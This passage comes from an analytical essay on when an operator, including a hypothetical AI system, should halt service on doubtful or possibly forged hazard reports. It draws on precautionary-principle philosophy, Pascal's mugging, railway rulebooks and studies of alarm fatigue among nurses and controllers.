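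Because the evidence is so divided, the shutoffs are a poor example of a halt that clearly does more good than harm. They may still be sensible on the windiest days and in the driest places. PG&E can instead set its equipment to cut the current as soon as it detects a fault. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, found that this reduced ignitions by 82% on high-risk days. Where such an alternative exists, the benefit of a full shutoff is only the harm it prevents beyond what the alternative would prevent.

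### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible harms before they are proven. Weak versions only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a risky activity, and require restrictions even when nobody can show that serious harm is likely. An AI system that followed a strong version would halt on every hazard report it couldn't refute.

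Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In California, it would forbid both leaving power lines on, because they might start a fire, and turning them off, because somebody's breathing equipment might stop. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only one of the two risks.

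Sunstein's objection applies to trains too, since a halt might lead a passenger to climb down onto the track. But that risk is tiny compared with the risk of driving a full train onto a broken bridge, and any sensible operator would accept it. So the objection leaves room for precaution, but it shows that an operator has to compare how large and how likely the harms on each side are. A rule based only on whether harm is possible omits that comparison.

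Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower version. Gardiner, a philosopher, asks when it is reasonable to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Drawing on John Rawls, he argues that it is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- The decision maker has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
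- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic possibilities.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree on only one point, that the principle requires a realistic threat.

The first night at Lancaster meets these conditions fairly well. The staff could not reliably estimate the probability that the damage in the picture was real, running trains for another ninety minutes would have gained little, a derailment would have been unacceptable, and bridges do sometimes break after earthquakes. The case for halting would be weaker if similar pictures arrived every night. Always halting would then cut a substantial part of the railway's service, and the railway could no longer say that it cared little about that loss. Colonial's case for staying shut similarly weakened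 as fuel ran out.

An operator often has some information about probabilities, even if it is vague. It might think the chance of a broken bridge is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, with no reason to favour either figure. If it averages them, it gets about 1 in 200, well above the bridge's halt threshold of 1 in 1,000. As with an uncertain loss, the higher figure dominates the average. Someone who thinks equal weights are arbitrary may prefer maximin, but maximin gives the same answer whether the higher figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

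*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better reason for focusing on the worst case than unknown probabilities are. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. For example, a water company might reasonably accept fifty small interruptions to avoid one poisoning, even if the expected losses were equal. An AI operator can follow this approach if its owners decide how much extra weight to give disasters. They should apply the same weight to disasters caused by halting, or they will bias the operator toward halting.

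The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep precaution without the paralysis. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the three parts of his version:

- A general requirement to avoid decision rules that let scientific uncertainty paralyse them.
- A "tripod", which specifies a type of harm, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take.
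- Proportionality between the precaution and the harm.

Steel explains proportionality through two tests. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it because of its side effects. It should also be efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

Suppose an operator's rule is to act whenever there is credible evidence that people could die. On a railway, a brief stop for a credible report of a broken bridge would normally pass the consistency test, because there is rarely comparable evidence that the stop could kill someone. A grid operator that used the same rule to black out a city would fail, because there is good evidence that long power cuts kill people. It would need a smaller measure, such as cutting off one line, or stronger evidence before a blackout. The test is a useful check on any proposed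 halt rule, but someone still has to decide how much evidence counts as credible.

Some critics doubt that any single principle of precaution can guide these decisions. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, recalls that the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. An AI operator might likewise do better with separate rules for bridges, tunnels and power lines, as long as its designers can explain why the rules differ.

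### When the sender names an enormous disaster

A forger can exploit any operator that gives great weight to the worst case. On the bridge, the halt threshold is 1 in 1,000 for a £10 million disaster. If the sender claims £10 billion in damage and the operator believes that figure, the threshold falls to 1 in a million. For £10 trillion, it is 1 in a billion. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure a message was false, and the sender can make the figure as large as they like.

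Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return with ten times its contents. When Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise much less believable.

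The mugger then claims to have magic powers and to come from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it. Multiplying the reward by its probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

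An operator that reasoned like this could be pushed towards either halting or continuing. One sender might say that running the next train will destroy the country, and another that stopping it will. The operator would obey whoever claimed the greater harm, unless it was much more confident that this sender was lying.

One reply is to cap utility, the measure of how good or bad an outcome is. Beyond some point, promising more happy days would then add almost nothing to the value of the mugger's offer. This is controversial as a claim about ethics, because it can imply that a disaster a thousand times larger than an already enormous one is hardly worse.

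An AI operator can use a less controversial limit based on facts about its own infrastructure. If a bridge failure could kill at most 500 people, and the owners value preventing each death at £2 million, the largest loss of life would count as £1 billion. Ignoring other damage, the threshold for halting could not fall below about 1 in 100,000, whatever the message claimed. An operator that gave the £10 trillion story a one-in-a-million chance would therefore keep the trains running. Each site needs its own limit because a dam above a city could do far more harm than a rail bridge. The limit's designers also have to allow for things they may have missed, such as a gas main attached to the bridge.

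Pascal's own remark suggests another reply, which is to believe a claim less as its stakes rise. This stops a forger from gaining by exaggeration only if credence falls by at least the same factor as the claimed loss rises. Suppose the operator gives an anonymous warning of a £10 million loss a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true. The expected loss is £5,000, too little to justify a halt that costs £10,000. If the forger raises the claimed loss to £10 billion and the operator's credence falls by the same factor of 1,000, the expected loss is still £5,000. But if credence falls by a factor of only 32, the expected loss rises to about £156,000 and the operator halts.

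The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this sort, which reduces a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people it would affect. Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise claims probable enough to deserve attention, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. An engineer who reports that a dam is failing will describe an enormous disaster because a failing dam could cause one. The low base rate of dam failures already counts against the report, so penalising it again for the size of the claimed loss would probably count that rarity twice. The penalty makes more sense for an anonymous message with a huge claimed loss and no details.

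The remaining reply is that a policy should be judged by the behaviour it invites. In some versions of the mugging, the mugger threatens to hurt people unless he gets the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the victim can avoid the problem in this version by committing in advance to ignoring blackmail. A mugger who knows that threats never work has less reason to make them.

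Part of this reply applies to operators too. If a rule of halting for every huge claim would attract more forged reports, its designers should account for those extra reports when choosing the rule. But ignoring all warnings would be a mistake, because a crack in a bridge remains whether or not the operator heeds the warning. Even with an explicit threat, a commitment to ignore it helps only if the sender knows about the commitment and cares whether the trains stop, and someone who has already planted a bomb may not.

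All three replies work best against extravagant claims, which a competent forger can avoid making. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a similar point with a mugger who cites plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities instead of claiming magic powers. The Lancaster picture showed damage that an earthquake could have caused, on a bridge where the worst possible accident was well within any sensible limit. The staff had no enormous number to discount and no threat to ignore.

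## What do railway rulebooks require when a report is doubtful?

When a doubtful report comes in, railway staff follow written rules and rarely estimate a probability themselves. Whoever wrote the rules has already decided how much doubt should stop a train. An AI operator on a railway would probably follow the same rules or similar ones.

Hundreds of North American railroads, including BNSF and Union Pacific, use the General Code of Operating Rules, whose ninth edition took effect in September 2025 (General Code of Operating Rules Committee, 2025). In the United States, *Grade Crossing Safety*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, also sets minimum duties for railroads that learn of broken warning signals at level crossings. British signallers use the *General signalling regulations* (2024), a part of the national Rule Book from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards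 body.

### Taking the safe course

Rule 1.1.1 of the American code reads, "In case of doubt or uncertainty, take the safe course." It doesn't define the safe course, which may be a stop or just a lower speed. Other rules specify it for particular cases.

If the people in the cab disagree about what a signal showed, they must act on the most restrictive version that any of them saw. Suppose each of two crew members independently misses a stop signal 1% of the time, and wrongly sees one 1% of the time. Under this rule, the train runs past a stop signal only if both miss it, which happens once in 10,000 times. However, needless halts nearly double, to about 2%. The rule is still worthwhile when a missed hazard is a thousand times as bad as a needless halt, as it is on the imaginary bridge.

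Under Rule 9.4, if a signal light is out, or shows white where it should show a colour, the crew must assume the most restrictive indication that the signal can give. The only exception is for older signals that also have a semaphore, a mechanical arm whose position gives the same information as the light. A crew that can plainly see the arm may go by that instead.

Crews sometimes have to take precautions even when nobody has reported a hazard. Under rule 6.21, trains in unusually heavy rain, storms or high water must approach bridges and culverts prepared to stop. Bad weather raises the chance of damage at every bridge on the line, much as the earthquake did at Lancaster, and crews must act on that higher base rate. If water covers the track, they must wait until somebody has inspected it.

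British signallers have a similar rule for vague requests. Railway staff sometimes ask a signaller to stop trains so that they can work beside a failed train or fetch something from the track. If the person asking isn't sure which lines need protection, regulation 13.1.2 requires the signaller to stop trains on all lines. On a four-track railway, three of those stoppages may be unnecessary. The regulation applies to requests from staff, not to warnings from the public.

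Both rulebooks account for the risk of stopping a train. An American control operator must not change a signal to Stop in front of a closely approaching train until its engineer has confirmed that the train can stop there, except to avoid an accident. British signallers face similar limits outside emergencies. Several American stop rules also require crews to stop "consistent with good train handling", which in practice means not braking so hard that the stop causes trouble.

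An AI operator would have difficulty applying the word "doubt". People use it loosely, and a signaller who feels sure that a call is a prank may not consider himself in doubt. Software that assigns a probability to every report will almost never assign exactly zero, so on a literal reading it would almost always be in doubt and take the safe course. Its designers would have to set a minimum probability that counts as doubt, and the halt threshold, p*, is the obvious candidate.

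### Stopping a train takes less proof than letting it go

Almost anybody can stop a train under the American code, even without a flag or knowledge of the official hand signals. Rule 5.3.4 makes "any object waved violently by any person on or near the track" a stop signal. Once the train has stopped for a flagman, the engineer must get a thorough explanation before moving again.

Crews must be much more careful with messages that let them proceed. In general, they must not act on a signal that they don't understand or that may be meant for another train. When a crew is directing a movement by radio, the engineer must ignore all hand signals except those to stop.

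The radio rules make the same distinction. Under rule 2.6, an employee must treat an incomplete or unintelligible message as if nobody had sent it, unless it contains information that may affect people's safety or cause damage to property. In that case, the employee must take the safe course, and stop if necessary until the message is clear. If static cuts off a message, a crew that heard "you have authority to" should stay put, but a crew that heard "bridge" and "washed out" should slow down or stop.

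The General Code of Operating Rules requires stricter steps for formal orders sent by radio. A crew member must write the order down and repeat it to the dispatcher, who controls train movements. The conductor and the engineer must each have a written copy before anyone acts on it, and every crew member must read and understand it. These steps apply to orders that restrict speed as well as those that give permission to use a track. However, a crew that overheard a warning of a broken rail would still have to take the safe course without waiting for anyone to write it down.

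Getting past a stop signal on a centrally controlled line takes several steps:

1. The crew contacts the control operator.
2. The operator makes sure that the route is correctly set and that no conflicting train is on it or has permission to enter it.
3. The operator gives permission in a fixed form of words that names the train and the location.
4. The train moves off at restricted speed, which means slowly enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, and never above 20 mph.

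If the signal protects a drawbridge, a crew member must also check that the bridge is in position. So even after the operator has checked the route and given permission, the crew has to keep looking for anything the operator missed.

British signallers use an authority number as a credential for reopening a line they have blocked for staff. They give the number to the staff member when they block the line, and they keep it blocked until that person reports that the work is finished and quotes the number back. Staff don't need a number to request the block.

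A dropped phone call can also count as a warning. At certain approved places, a signaller may let a named member of staff cross the tracks while they stay on the phone together. If the call drops before the signaller hears that everyone is clear, the next train must stop and then approach with caution. The cause is usually a flat battery or poor reception, but the signaller can't rule out that somebody is still on the track.

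Releasing a train requires more proof than stopping it because wrongly proceeding does far more harm than wrongly stopping. With a halt threshold of 1 in 1,000, a warning justifies stopping if it makes a hazard just 0.1% likely, while a message that releases the train has to leave the operator at least 99.9% sure that the line is safe. A half-heard shout can easily justify stopping but will hardly ever justify releasing the train.

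### A warning flag that nobody can explain

American track workers put up coloured flags to warn of work or damaged track ahead, and the dispatcher normally issues a matching written order. Sometimes a crew meets a flag with no order. The order may have gone astray, somebody may have forgotten to take the flag down, or a worker may have found a problem and put up a flag before calling the dispatcher. The crew can't tell which, and has to follow these rules:

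| What the crew finds | What they do | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow flag (slow down ahead) | From two miles past the flag, go no faster than 10 mph | An order that explains the flag; or a green flag, once the rear of the train has passed it; or the rear being four miles past the yellow flag and the dispatcher confirming that no speed restriction is in effect |
| Yellow-red flag (be ready to stop) | Try to contact the employee in charge and prepare to stop for a red flag two miles on; if there is none, go at restricted speed | Instructions from the employee in charge; or the front wheels being four miles past the flag and the dispatcher confirming that no order protects workers or equipment there |
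| Red flag (stop) | Stop immediately and try to contact the employee in charge | Instructions from the employee in charge, including a speed and a distance |
| Unattended burning flare | Stop, then go on at restricted speed | The train being one mile past the flare |

The yellow flag rule, 5.4.2B, takes effect two miles past the flag because workers normally place the flag two miles before the problem. The crew therefore slows down where the damage would be if the flag were genuine. If they find no explanation, they must travel the required distance and get the dispatcher's confirmation before speeding up. It makes sense that the dispatcher's records alone are not enough, since a missing record is the reason for the doubt.

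An unexplained yellow flag adds about 14 minutes to the trip of a mile-long freight train that would otherwise run at 50 mph, ignoring braking and acceleration. That is a modest delay for a flag that might mark a real defect, and far shorter than waiting for somebody to inspect several miles of track.

An unexplained red flag can delay a train much longer. The rule gives no distance after which the crew may carry on, so if they can't reach the employee in charge, they report the delay to the dispatcher and wait. If the flag is between the rails, they must not proceed until an employee of the same class as the one who placed it has removed it.

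On some lines with automatic signals, a crew that can't reach the dispatcher may pass a stop signal without permission if the train already has authority to use the track beyond it. The train must move 100 feet past the signal, wait five minutes, and then continue at restricted speed. Moving forward presumably lets the signalling system detect the train and warn other trains, and the wait gives them time to react. An AI operator would need a similar fallback, or a broken radio could leave its trains stopped indefinitely.

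### When the sender's job decides the response

American rules on level crossings classify reports partly by who sent them. Part 234 of the Code of Federal Regulations calls a report of faulty crossing signals "credible" if it gives specific information about an identified crossing and comes from a railway employee, a police officer, a highway traffic official or another public employee acting in an official capacity. The same information from anyone else is a "public report" if it arrives through the railroad's emergency phone line.

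The most serious fault is an activation failure, in which the lights or gates give road users less than 20 seconds' warning of a train, or none. After a credible report of one, the railroad must notify train crews and the police, and arrange another way of warning traffic. What trains may do then depends on who is at the crossing:

- With a properly equipped flagger for each direction of traffic, or at least one uniformed police officer, trains may run at normal speed.
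- With a flagger who can't cover every direction, they may go through at up to 15 mph.
- With nobody there, each train must stop and let a crew member get down to halt the traffic before the locomotive crosses.

If the signals are instead warning road users when no train is coming, or are only partly working, trains may pass at up to 15 mph without a flagger. The danger is smaller because drivers still see some warning.

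When a member of the public reports an activation failure, the railroad must promptly try to warn the crews of approaching trains, then call the police, and then investigate. The regulation doesn't require trains to stop in the meantime. Only a report from an official can make every train stop before anyone has checked the signals. If the railroad finds that the signals have failed, it must take the same measures as after a credible report.

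Whether a report comes from an official or a member of the public is a crude measure of its reliability. A retired signalling engineer who films the failed lights is a member of the public, while a city gardener who phones in on duty would probably count as an official. But a railroad can apply the rule in seconds, and officials probably make fewer mistakes on average.

The distinction doesn't apply when something is blocking the track. If anyone calls the emergency line to report a stalled car on a crossing, the railroad must warn crews, call the police, investigate, and have the obstruction removed. The regulation gives no reason for treating all callers alike here. The reason may be that a car on the rails is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a bystander may not know how crossing lights are supposed to behave.

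Part 234's rules for public reports apply only to warnings that arrive in specified ways, so a photograph on social media like the one of Carlisle Bridge would not trigger them. A railroad could still choose to act on the photograph, since Part 234 sets only minimum duties.

In practice, crews may stop for public reports anyway. Under rule 6.32.2 of the American operating code, a crew that learns of an activation failure must stop and protect the crossing, even if they can see the signals working. The rule sets no condition on who made the original report, so if a dispatcher passes on a passer-by's call as an activation failure, the train will stop just as it would for a police officer's.

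Working lights don't cancel the report, because a crew that sees them flashing on arrival can't tell whether they started 20 seconds earlier or two seconds earlier. The flashing is therefore weak evidence against the fault. If the report is of a false or partial activation, seeing the devices work is more informative, and the crew may then cross at up to 15 mph without stopping.

### When a lorry hits a bridge

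When a bridge is struck, British signallers follow different procedures depending on whether it carries the railway or crosses above it. If it carries the railway, they must stop trains over it, unless local instructions allow otherwise, and send for a bridge examiner. Trains stay stopped until the examiner decides whether they may cross and at what speed.

If the road crosses above the railway, the signaller can use a train to examine the line. The driver stops short of the bridge and looks for damage or debris. If none is obvious, the train passes underneath at no more than 5 mph. If the driver reports that the line appears safe, later trains may pass at up to 20 mph until an examiner arrives. A driver has a fair chance of seeing anything that a damaged bridge overhead has dropped on the track, but can't see whether a bridge underneath the train will bear its weight.

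RSSB bars signallers from using a train to examine the line after reports of subsidence, broken rails or bridge damage that a road vehicle didn't cause. A competent engineer must examine it instead. The Lancaster picture showed this kind of bridge damage, so sending a slow train across would not have been an acceptable way to check the bridge.

Some reports of a vehicle hitting a bridge arrive after several trains have crossed. The signaller must then try to find out when it happened, what type of vehicle it was, and whether anyone has reported damage. The earlier crossings are some evidence that a bridge carrying the railway is sound, but the signaller must still stop trains first. Operations Control, the railway's central control office, may then let certain trains cross at certain speeds.

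Rulebooks also set conditions for resuming normal service. Even if a driver examines the line after a reported track defect and says it looks safe, trains must go no faster than 20 mph until an engineer confirms that it is safe. If a track circuit, the electrical sensor that detects trains, seems to fail but starts working again before a technician arrives, signallers may trust it only after at least three trains have passed over it and it has worked correctly for each train and between trains.

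According to Network Rail's *Our protocols for what happens after a bridge strike*, the police treat a bridge strike as a potentially critical incident. Network Rail and the police have agreed what each side's control office should do. Network Rail has also worked out further procedures with highway authorities to keep people safe while limiting delays to trains and road traffic.

The 1,666 strikes in 2024/25 cost about £7,200 each and caused 186,384 minutes of delay, according to Network Rail (2025). That is about 112 minutes per strike, or about £64 per minute of delay. Network Rail's figures for the following year give about 109 minutes per strike. The yearly number of strikes has stayed between 1,532 and 1,864 since 2020/21, so it is fairly predictable.

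These figures give a rough test of whether stopping is worthwhile. If a missed hazard would cost £10 million, as on the imaginary bridge, halting at a cost of £12 million a year pays for itself only if it prevents slightly more than one accident a year, or about one per 1,400 strikes. If an accident would cost £100 million, preventing one about every eight years is enough. The true break-even rate is lower, because some of the £12 million comes from bridges that were damaged and had to close anyway. The total also includes strikes on bridges above the railway, where trains may keep moving slowly.

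Faster inspections would make the rule less disruptive without making it less cautious. At Harlaxton Road in Grantham, Network Rail is trying out cameras and impact sensors that let engineers assess the bridge within seconds of a collision. With that equipment, engineers could verify many strike reports and quickly dismiss a report of a collision that never happened.

### Which rules depend on honest senders

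The rules are mostly designed for people who are mistaken, unclear or out of contact. Rule 2.11 of the General Code of Operating Rules bans false emergency messages, but it applies to railway employees. The criminal penalties for false reports in Part 234 cover documents that the regulation requires people to file, not hoax calls to the emergency line. Other laws may well punish a hoaxer, but the trains will already have stopped by then.

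The low standard of proof for stopping a train depends most heavily on people rarely waving at trains unless they have seen something wrong. Somebody who waves a coat as a prank has to stand near the track, can stop only the trains that pass, and may get caught. These difficulties prevent many of the false reports that verification would otherwise have to catch. Someone who sends a forged radio message or online picture avoids most of these difficulties and can reach many places in a day.

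Judging reports by the sender's job also fails if people can lie about their jobs. Part 234's definition of a credible report includes no test of whether a caller is a police officer. An impostor can therefore make every train stop at an unattended crossing, whereas an anonymous call would only produce warnings and an investigation. The requirement for specific details does little to stop this, because railroads must post signs at the crossing with the information needed to report a problem.

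Graded responses work better. An operator that runs at 10 mph past an unexplained yellow flag loses about 15 minutes if the flag is fake, and it doesn't have to decide whether anyone was lying. The forger can put up more flags, but each one does limited harm.

Conditions for lifting a restriction are most robust when they rely on inspection rather than somebody's word. A bridge examiner's findings don't depend on whether the original caller was honest, confused or malicious. But if a crew can speed up because someone on the radio claims to be the employee in charge, an impostor could send a train into a group of track workers. This would be far worse than a needless halt, so an AI operator should demand the strongest proof of identity for messages that lift a restriction.

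None of these rules lets staff weaken their response to a report because earlier ones were false. A signaller who hears that a lorry has hit the bridge in Hinckley for the twenty-sixth time in a year must follow the same procedure as the first time, unless local instructions differ. This protects the railway against someone who sends false reports to make staff ignore later ones, but not against someone who wants to cause disruption. At £7,200 each, five forged bridge strike reports a day would cost about £13 million a year, more than all the real strikes cost in 2024/25.

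## What do repeated false alarms do to human operators?

People who hear many alarms that need no action may start responding to alarms more slowly or weakly, which is called alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence for it comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen goes outside preset limits. Researchers can use video to time how long a nurse takes to arrive.

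Hospital studies show how staff respond when nearly all the alarms they hear turn out not to matter. Nobody forges these alarms, though, so the studies can't show how staff behave once they suspect a hoaxer.

### Few hospital alarms need a response

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Monitors at the 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were only text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

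Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth could produce a trace that looked like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. That figure is a rough guide at best, because one patient with a weak heart signal set off 45% of the alarms they checked. The share of false alarms varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia.

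Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true, and in 334 of those one patient's implanted device quickly ended the episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The rest were too short to call for drugs under the treatment guidelines. So nurses had to pick out the roughly one in 320 alarms that signalled an emergency.

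### Response times on video

An alarm can be true but unimportant, so researchers often ask whether it was "actionable". Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and staff responded, or should have responded, by treating the patient or consulting a colleague. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 13% of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in intensive care, compared with 1% on the general ward.

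They then measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. Their statistical model gave these response times:

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
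| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the raw ward data, though, the median response was no slower after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The difference was in the slowest quarter of responses, which took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. Only 58 ward alarms were in the 80-or-more group, so a few afternoons of slow responses could have had a large effect.

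The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse who has answered dozens of alarms from one child may have fallen behind with other patients, and would then respond slowly even if they took every alarm seriously.

Bonafide and colleagues published a larger study in 2017 that could adjust for such differences. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children at the same hospital for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The median response took 10.4 minutes, but it varied a great deal with the circumstances:

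| Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other alarm: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 minutes | Nurse with more than two patients: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse with under a year's experience: 4.4 minutes | More experienced nurse: 8.8 minutes |
| Child on the complex care service: 5.3 minutes | Other children: 11.1 minutes |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | They had not: 10.7 minutes |
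| No family in the room: 6.3 minutes | Family in the room: 11.7 minutes |

In the larger study, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded. That study deserves more weight, so the evidence that a burst of false alarms slows nurses down within a single shift is fairly weak. Years of false alarms may still slow them down. Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, which may reflect long exposure, but they may also have become better at guessing which alarms could wait.

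The nurses seem to have guessed well. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they reached the patient in under a minute, on average, when an alarm was actionable. But the study included only 50 such alarms, so it can't rule out an occasional dangerous delay.

More recent figures from Sweden also show that staff keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms become more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm on the monitor, and 132 seconds for a low-severity one. An extra 250 alarms an hour, roughly the difference between 5 a.m. and a busy afternoon, would add about 2 seconds for high-severity alarms and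 52 seconds for low-severity ones. These times may make the response look a little better than it was, because staff can confirm an alarm without doing much for the patient. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were true.

### Why people respond slowly

A nurse may respond slowly to an alarm because they no longer notice the sound, because they are busy with someone else, or because they have judged that the alarm is probably unimportant. Researchers often call all three alarm fatigue, but desensitisation, workload and reasonable distrust of unreliable alarms need different remedies.

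The classic work on desensitisation is by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who described his experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear when the threat was repeated. This is good evidence that a cancelled threat makes the next one less frightening, but people who feel less fear aren't necessarily less likely to act, since a signaller can stop trains while calm.

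The Philadelphia nurses answered alarms for lethal rhythms nine times as fast as other alarms, so they can hardly have simply stopped noticing alarms. Other attempts to detect desensitisation have been inconclusive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and the questionnaire relied on nurses' descriptions of themselves rather than measuring their responses to alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue.

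Workload must explain some of the delay. The 11,745 alarms in Philadelphia came to about 21 an hour for each child. A nurse with three such patients who spent one minute on every alarm would need 64 minutes in each hour for alarms alone. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time on alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points out that nurses often have several patients whose alarms can sound at once. Answering one alarm promptly can therefore mean leaving another.

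Staff may also leave an alarm for a colleague to handle. Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 people, several of whom thought the whole team was responsible for alarms. One physician said that colleagues sometimes failed to react because they assumed an alarm was somebody else's problem. Adding staff might therefore help less than expected unless one person is clearly responsible for alarms.

The best evidence that operators discount alarms reasonably is that nurses use other information to decide which ones to answer. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, monitored ten babies in a Dutch neonatal unit for about 2,400 hours. Nurses who were outside the room came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms, but half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common kind, stopped within 10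 seconds. Nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms, and they came more readily to unstable babies than to chronically ill ones. They carried handheld devices that showed each critical alarm, so they could assess it without walking to the room.

### Matching the response rate to the reliability

Without such clues, people often respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. The psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in 1995 by interrupting students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none.

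Probability matching, which means responding to alarms at the rate they prove true, is usually a mistake. If alarms are indistinguishable and 75% of them are true, an operator who responds to a random 75% handles 62.5% correctly (0.75² + 0.25²), while one who responds to all of them handles 75% correctly. The loss is far greater when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. On the imaginary bridge, where one report in 500 is true and halting for every report is worthwhile, a human controller who matched would halt for only one in 500 and miss almost every real hazard.

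Operators are right to believe an alarm less after many false ones, because the base rate of real hazards among alarms has fallen. But it is a mistake for them to respond proportionally less often, since even a 1% chance that an alarm is real may justify acting every time. A forger trying to exhaust operators can either send enough false reports to fill their time or make reports so unreliable that operators stop acting on them even when they have time. Hiring more staff helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

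### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. If a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the household learns to ignore it, and compliance falls. They may still rely on it completely when it is silent, because they expect such a sensitive detector to go off in a real fire. If a detector has missed a fire, reliance falls instead, and people start checking the kitchen themselves.

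In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to do a task like flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display became more prone to false alerts, the students complied with the alerts less but did better at the flying task. They may have gained time by ignoring alerts, or by looking for traffic less often because they trusted that no alert meant no traffic nearby.

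Suppose software screens reports about the imaginary bridge and passes only the more convincing ones to a human controller. With the best criterion for a sensitivity of 2, about one in 142 alerts is true, and a report that the software holds back has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being true. With a stricter criterion that catches 58% of real hazards, one in 32 alerts is true, so the controller would probably take alerts more seriously, but the chance that a held-back report is true rises to about 1 in 1,100. A study that measures only response times would detect the improved response to alerts but not the increased risk from held-back reports.

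### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

Air traffic control should be a good place to find the cry-wolf effect. US controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts in en-route control were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings about aircraft flying too low.

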